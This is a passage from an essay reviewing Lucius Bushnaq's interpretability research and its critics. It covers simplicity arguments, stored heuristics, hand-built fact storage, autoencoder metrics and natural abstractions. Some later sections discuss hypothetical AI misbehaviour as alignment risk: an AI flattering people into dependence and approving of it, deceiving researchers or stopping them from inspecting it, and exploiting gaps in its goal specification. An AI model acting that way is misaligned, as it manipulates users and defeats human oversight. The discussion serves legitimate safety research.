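The main objection, which the researchers Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob raised in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a December 2024 dialogue with Bushnaq, is that gradient descent can miss very simple solutions. For example, a lamp might be connected to 100 switches so that it is on whenever an odd number of switches in some hidden group are on. It takes only 100 bits to specify the group, and anyone who knows what kind of rule to look for can find it with linear algebra from slightly more than 100 examples. But gradient descent has to improve a guess in small steps, and a guess that gets just one switch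 wrong predicts the lamp no better than a coin toss, so the network gets no signal that it is close.

Bushnaq agreed, and said that his story was a simplified first approximation. That concession weakens his argument. He starts from networks that do generalise, so he doesn't need training to find every simple solution, but the theorem he uses to infer a small λ from good predictions is about Bayesian learners. In a comment on *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Hänni added that gradient descent differs so much from Bayesian learning that its success is little evidence that Bayesian networks would generalise well.

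Whether the theory carries over is partly an empirical question. Jesse Hoogland said in AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024) that much of the work is testing whether predictions from the Bayesian setting hold for gradient descent. Vaintrob has reported an encouraging case, in which estimates of λ closely tracked the complexity of networks that had learned to add numbers as on a clock face. Researchers already knew the algorithm these networks used, which is unusual.

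But in *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*, Vaintrob also describes a result that doesn't fit the picture of flat directions, even for Bayesian learning. In the regime he considers relevant, the network behaves, to a first approximation, as if each neuron's input weights were drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The volume of good settings there doesn't depend mainly on the surroundings of one especially flat solution.

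### Memorised endgames and piles of heuristics

Segerie objected in the debate that parts of a network may have no short description. Strong chess players memorise how to play certain endgames, and a chess program's "heuristics" might be memorised too.

Bushnaq accepted that networks store a lot of data, such as the name of Tom Cruise's mother, but he argued that this data can be separated from the rest of the algorithm. A table of 200 countries and their capitals takes thousands of bits and can't be compressed much, but it is easy to understand. The difficult part is the rest of the algorithm, which has to determine when to look something up. A chess program also plays well in positions it hasn't encountered before, so it can't consist only of stored games.

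This is a good answer, but it narrows the claim, since only the part of the network that generalises needs a short description. Someone also has to be able to separate that part from the stored data, which may be hard if both share the same neurons, as mechanisms in superposition can.

Heuristics are a harder case for him because they do generalise. Hänni described a picture in which training produces many small circuits and the network adds up their outputs. The picture is based on Vaintrob's work with others on networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. Each circuit translates the problem into a smaller one, solves it and translates the answer back, but does only somewhat better than chance. The network as a whole still works very well. For example, if 1,001 independent circuits each get a yes-or-no question right 55 per cent of the time, the majority answer will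 be right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

Such a network could still have a fairly short description if someone could state the recipe that produces all its circuits. Hänni thought this plausible for group operations. Language is much less tidy, and if its heuristics have no common recipe, each could be simple and the complete list still enormous. Bushnaq replied to Segerie that heuristics must be simple because they work on new data, but this argument applies to each heuristic and doesn't limit how many there are.

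He accepts that heuristics can exist alongside general algorithms. In *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a post from August 2026, he imagines a model that has learned a proper method for calculating logarithms but also a bad habit of expecting the answer to start with a 2. He expects a capable model to notice and correct this habit, for instance when code that relies on the answer fails to model a bridge in a storm. He doesn't expect it to correct flaws in its values in the same way, because there is no similar test of those in the world. He still believes that training favours simplicity, but he thinks this helps abilities generalise much more than it helps good values generalise.

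### Short but unreadable

Segerie told Bushnaq that this was probably one of the best arguments he had ever heard that interpretability is feasible, but added that a short description might still be impossible for any human to understand.

The theory measures volume in weight space, which leaves open the possibility that a network has a short description that doesn't explain how it works. Suppose two people have the same long list of random weight settings. If one setting in 2^C behaves like the trained network, the first match will probably come around entry 2^C, so one person can identify it to the other by giving its position in the list, a number of about C bits. That number is a short description of the network, but nobody could learn how the network works by studying it. Similarly, compressed files are unreadable because any pattern left in them could be used to compress them further.

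Bushnaq expects something better because he thinks things that work in many different environments tend to have parts that people can understand separately. This is a generalisation from experience, and the theorems don't support it. Vaintrob offered a different reason in the dialogue. He thinks that because gradient descent has to reach a solution through small improvements, it often finds one that is more modular than the simplest solution. If so, the modularity Bushnaq is looking for comes largely from the limits of gradient descent, which his argument from simplicity leaves out.

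## What complete reverse-engineering would need, and the part natural abstractions play

Bushnaq wants more than a short description, because a short description can still explain nothing. In the debate with Segerie, he imagined someone trying to learn what a laptop's software does from a complete record of which transistors were on or off while it ran. Asking whether each transistor belongs to the web browser wouldn't help her, because every program uses the same transistors. She should instead look for the translation from patterns of transistors to program code, which is much the same for many kinds of processor and software. The code would divide into largely independent programs, such as a browser and an operating system, made up of functions that she could read one at a time. It would also account for everything the transistors do, which is why Bushnaq objects to calling such a description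 "high-level".

Segerie doubted that anything so neat exists for language models. He pointed to a well-known study of how GPT-2 decides whether to continue a sentence with "John" or "Mary". The circuit it describes is already huge, yet it doesn't account for all of the model's performance on even this one task. Bushnaq blamed the study's choice to explain the model in terms of attention heads, the units that engineers divide attention layers into. He sees no reason why the real mechanisms should follow those divisions. In 2023 he could think of only one reverse-engineering that was probably right, Nanda's account of a small network that adds numbers the way hours add on a clock face.

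He also proposed a test of understanding. People who understood how a language model talks could write a program that talks, without training a network, just as anyone who understands the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to split a signal into its frequencies, can program it. Passing this test would show that they knew some way to produce language, but it might not be the network's way, so he also wants the description to match the network.

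### The engine and the parts

None of this requires listing everything in the network. Bushnaq compares himself to a seventeenth-century scholar who is looking at a Toyota Corolla and has no idea how such a thing could move. The scholar needs a basic grasp of combustion engines much more than a drawing of every plate and cable.

Bushnaq guesses that stored facts and common word sequences take up much of GPT-4's weights. Engineers in 2006 could already build and search large databases, but they couldn't write a program with any real grasp of what a strawberry is. Once researchers have separated out the stored material and looked at a few examples, they can leave most of it unread.

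Commenters doubted that a language model has main parts that can be explained briefly, the way a car has an engine. One suspected that a short sketch of how GPT-4 works would be disappointing, and that an illuminating account might be extremely complex. If a model talks by using thousands of unrelated heuristics, there is nothing to describe beyond the list of them. Bushnaq has since conceded part of this, writing in a comment that gradual learning can in theory produce very large circuits with no meaningful parts, as long as each small addition helps. But he added that most of the solutions he cares about seem to have at least some structure.

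In his 2026 plan, AI agents do most of the interpretation by trying to rewrite each piece of a decomposed language model as an ordinary program, which then replaces the piece. He scores each program on how much of the piece's contribution to the computation it reproduces and on its compressed length, excluding comments. His group has begun with the early layers of a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, a language model developed in China. Smarter agents seem to do better, but the estimates of which pieces matter have been less accurate than he would like.

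Both scores could improve without anybody understanding more, since a program can be accurate and compact but still opaque. As a further test, Bushnaq has suggested letting agents study the programs and seeing whether they then do better at coding a language model by hand. He thought a hand-written program would probably perform well enough if it matched a model with 10 million parameters, provided it wasn't much bigger than that model. A bigger program could match the model just by storing common phrases.

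### Storing facts by hand

Memorised facts are a good place to practise reverse-engineering because they follow no hidden rule, so the only thing to discover is how the network stores them. In July 2026, Bushnaq and his co-authors posted *Challenge*, which invites readers to choose a network's weights without gradient descent or any other general-purpose optimiser. The network receives two tokens and must answer with a label. The labels are assigned at random, so the network can only memorise them. Someone who knows how trained networks store facts should be able to store about as many by hand as a trained network does.

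The construction in *Challenge* gives each label a different set of neurons, and the sets overlap. Switching on a label's neurons whenever that label is right doesn't guarantee that they will have the highest total activation. Suppose "red" has neurons 1 and 2, "blue" has neurons 3 and 4, and an input that should give "red" produces the activations 0.2, 0.3, 2 and 0. Only red has all its neurons on, but its total is 0.5 and blue's is 2.

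So the construction instead uses weights that keep all of a label's neurons at exactly zero when the label is right, and the network subtracts those neurons' activations from the label's score. If the activations are 0, 0, 2 and 0, red scores 0 and blue scores −2. No label can score more than 0, so it doesn't matter how strongly the other neurons respond. The method fails only when a wrong label's neurons are all at zero too.

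At 90 per cent accuracy, a trained network stores about 9.7 times as many facts as a fully hand-made network of the same size. If only the input weights are hand-made and the output weights are trained, the gap shrinks to about 3.5 times. When every answer has to be right, the fully hand-made networks do even worse, and the gap widens as the networks grow.

Bushnaq soon reported in the comments that he and his colleague Dan Braun had set AI agents to work on the problem. The agents had found constructions that seemed to store about as much as trained networks, though he wanted to verify this before publishing. He then asked them for solutions whose weights also look like those of a trained network. This is a better target, because a hand-made network can equal a trained one without helping to explain how the trained one works. *Challenge* mentions an existing construction that did better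 than its own in early tests but wasn't adopted because it seemed very unlike anything gradient descent would learn.

### How much of the model survives

Researchers often test a sparse autoencoder by replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and running the rest of the model. The usual score, "loss recovered", compares the resulting damage with the damage from deleting the activations. In an example from the discussion under one of Bushnaq's posts, the loss is 2 for the intact model, 3 with the autoencoder and 13 with the activations deleted, so the autoencoder recovers (13 − 3) ÷ (13 − 2), or 91 per cent, of the loss. The score is this high only because deleting the activations does so much damage.

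Bushnaq prefers to measure the damage by how much training compute it would take to produce an equally bad model. If every tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.5, for example, a rise in loss from 2 to 3 would mean that the damaged model was only as good as one trained with a hundredth of the compute. By this measure, the autoencoder would have kept 1 per cent of the model.

Around 2024, he guessed that most autoencoders kept between 1 and 10 per cent. The best he knew of, a GPT-4 autoencoder with a dictionary of 16 million entries, kept 10 per cent. These estimates are rough because they depend on choosing the right curve for how loss falls with compute. They also cover only the damage from an autoencoder at a single layer, and tracing a mechanism usually takes autoencoders at several layers.

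The 2026 decomposition by Braun and colleagues covered all the layers of a small language model. It did well by this measure with every piece switched on, but the sparse description, which a person might hope to read, still loses most of the model. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, the best cross-layer transcoder (a transcoder whose features can write to many later layers) reached 59 per cent token accuracy, though that figure doesn't translate directly into training compute.

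A perfect score wouldn't be enough either, because the network's own neurons reconstruct its activations perfectly, and they are what needed explaining. Another commenter thought a tool could do badly on Bushnaq's measure and still be useful, and wanted researchers to judge autoencoders by what they can be used for.

### Whose concepts are inside

Even pieces that faithfully describe a network might not match anything people have words for. In 2022 Bushnaq's camp team guessed that the abstractions a brain or network uses may literally be modules inside it, though they called the guess naive. If the guess is right, the natural abstraction hypothesis, that different minds converge on the same concepts, would help predict what the modules represent.

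By the time of the debate, Bushnaq was warning against relying on this. He disliked that so much interpretability research assumed that networks contain human concepts, and wanted to start from the mathematics of the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review Bushnaq co-wrote, also treats human and AI representations as different.

Segerie gave an example of how the assumption can limit what researchers find. Researchers had searched AlphaZero, a game-playing program, for concepts that chess players already use, such as whether a player can take the queen. They found such concepts but, he said, no new ones. Bushnaq replied that one can divide up a computation by looking for parts that don't affect each other, without knowing in advance what the parts do. His caution is compatible with the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the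 hypothesis predicts convergence on human concepts and a method that assumes this convergence can't test the prediction.

Natural latents offer limited help in the search, because the theory doesn't specify how a mind encodes its concepts. A network could store the temperature of the water in a kettle in one neuron or scramble it across a thousand. Both versions carry the same information, so the theory treats them as equivalent, but a researcher would find the second much harder to locate. When critics raised this problem in 2023, Wentworth agreed and said he had mainly been working on it for the past month.

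Wentworth also doubted that circuits alone would be enough. A neural network is itself a circuit, and people usually understand its inputs. If knowing the circuit and its inputs were enough to work out what the intermediate variables mean, there would be no interpretability problem. Parameter decomposition is a partial answer, since it looks for a simpler circuit than the one engineers start with. But someone still has to interpret the pieces, and labels can easily mislead, as with the "German" piece that also mattered for Italian.

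*The Plan*, Wentworth's 2025 research update, instead proposes checking the mathematics of abstraction against many ordinary physical systems, because he expects natural abstractions to be visible there too. This can show whether the world contains such abstractions, but finding out how minds or networks store them requires studying minds or networks directly.

### Strawberries and strange drinks

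Above all, Bushnaq wants abstractions to help with alignment. A well-known problem in the field is how to tell a superintelligence to copy a strawberry without destroying the world, an instruction nobody can write in mathematics. In a 2025 post about why he works on interpretability, Bushnaq suggested that nobody can write it partly because "strawberry" and "not destroying something" are fuzzy concepts, and nobody knows what a fuzzy concept looks like in code. GPT-4 clearly understands strawberries in some sense. If researchers knew how, they might be less confused about what such a concept is.

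A reader objected that a slightly wrong concept of human flourishing could still be disastrous if a superintelligence reshaped the galaxy to fit it. Bushnaq answered that he had only claimed to reduce the confusion, and that this wouldn't be enough to solve the problem of choosing a goal.

People also use concepts that they can't define. The introductory post *Natural Latents* gives the example of dogs, whose general properties are a natural latent because many individual dogs share them. Wentworth describes a customer in a foreign bar who points to a stranger's drink, asks for one of those, and gets what he expected. Pointing is enough because the customer and the bartender divide the world into similar categories, even though neither has a formal definition of the drink.

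Bushnaq wondered whether people could point a superintelligence at a goal like the one in QACI, a proposal that defines the goal as the result of a process nobody ever has to run. For example, the process could be a simulation of Earth in a time loop that ends once humanity has worked out what it really wants. An AI that couldn't run the simulation might still be able to reason about the result. Nobody can write the code for the simulation, mainly because nobody has a complete description of Earth to start from. Bushnaq suggested that a rough description might be enough if the natural concept closest to it was the right one.

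A supporter of QACI objected that its whole point was to be fully formal, because a superintelligence could fill the gaps in an informal definition with whatever values make its job easiest. Bushnaq replied that a rough description, plus the condition that it refers to a natural concept, would be close enough to a formal specification to withstand practically any amount of optimisation. In practice, researchers would search the AI's internals for its own version of the concept and point its values at that.

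This reply assumes that the AI thinks in terms of the concept. Another commenter pointed out that an AI could predict people accurately from low-level physics without using the concept of a strawberry. The paper *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) also assumes two agents that already make the same predictions about what they observe. A superintelligence would presumably predict many things better than people do, so the paper's guarantee doesn't directly cover a superintelligence and a person. Researchers would also have to look inside the AI after it had formed the concept but before it could stop or deceive them, and the supporter of QACI thought this might leave them no time.

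### From concepts to goals

A full map of an AI's concepts would not show its goals. Bushnaq doesn't expect to find a neat "goal circuit" in today's models, which he considers too incoherent to have one. A language model computes one token at a time, and its goals may only become apparent over many steps. Similarly, a programmer may understand every function in a program and still be unable to predict what it will do if it runs for a year. Bushnaq expects understanding goals to require a second stage of interpretability research, which can hardly begin before researchers understand the individual steps.

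In the debate, he gave the example of an AI agent that is asked for a T-shirt and sets out to start a T-shirt business. He wants to work out how the request, the software around the model and the circuits inside it combine to produce that goal, and then to predict the goals of other such systems. Segerie thought it plausible that models won't have a single clear goal, but warned that they might still deceive people.

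*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* explains why Bushnaq doesn't expect training to provide good goals by itself. Suppose training meant to teach niceness also rewards flattery, and the AI comes to enjoy making people dependent on it. If the AI notices this desire, it will judge the desire by its existing values and may well approve of it. Training can even select against good values. An AI with something like human empathy might stop to wonder whether solving ten million calculus problems in a row is right, and so do worse in training than one that just solves them. So an AI could understand very well what people value without caring about it. Natural abstractions would help people refer to the right goal, but people would still need a way to make the AI adopt it.

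### Are there quicker routes?

Segerie preferred to build understandable systems from scratch. An engineer who has to fix a bug in code she doesn't understand can patch it and hope the patch works, or rewrite that part from first principles. He thought rewriting would be easier, especially with language models to help. Bushnaq answered that people had tried for decades to program language by hand, with little success, and that the models of 2023 could only write programs that human programmers could also write. He expected an AI able to write GPT-3 from scratch to be smarter than people, and therefore dangerous to rely on before anyone had solved alignment.

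The agents reportedly did better at the hand-coding challenge than the researchers had, which weakens this argument a little, although storing random facts is much easier than producing language. Their success also helps Bushnaq's own plan, which now depends on agents. Bushnaq accepts that either route could make AI more powerful as well as safer, and notes that quantum mechanics made both lasers and atomic bombs possible.

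Others would settle for less than full understanding. Google DeepMind's team turned to pragmatic interpretability in late 2025, but arguments for that approach already existed. An earlier discussion, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, includes the argument that researchers should favour immediately useful projects because a field is healthier if people can evaluate its work in simple ways. *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* gives a more personal reason, that work on fundamental methods felt too far from the questions that had drawn its author to the subject.

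Bushnaq admitted in 2023 that interpretability had almost no practical use. He thought this was normal for a young science, since quantum mechanics wasn't useful at first either. But a research programme that will never work can also be useless in its early years, so the comparison is weak evidence that interpretability will become useful. His measurements of lost compute and hand-stored facts are a better answer to the pragmatists, because they can show whether the field is progressing before it has any applications. He objects to relying on quick methods mainly because researchers use them to look for signs of deception without a theory of how the model works, so he doesn't trust them to keep working on much smarter models.

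He wants that theory because he thinks people may have to align a superintelligence on the first try. As evidence that first-try success is possible, he cited LIGO, the gravitational-wave detector, which he thought probably had to work on the first build. A reader pointed out that the original LIGO ran from 2002 to 2010 and detected nothing, though its builders learned about the sources of noise that a better detector would have to deal with. The reader concluded that people usually need to fail a few times first. LIGO therefore supports Bushnaq's view that good theory matters, but it is evidence against expecting theory alone to be enough.

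In 2025 he already doubted there would be time to finish the project, and wanted humanity to try to get more. AI agents have since sped up some of his group's work considerably. He now thinks it somewhat plausible that the plan to turn language models into readable programs could succeed fairly soon. But he doubts success would help without a pause in AI development, because using the insight to align a superintelligence would take much longer.
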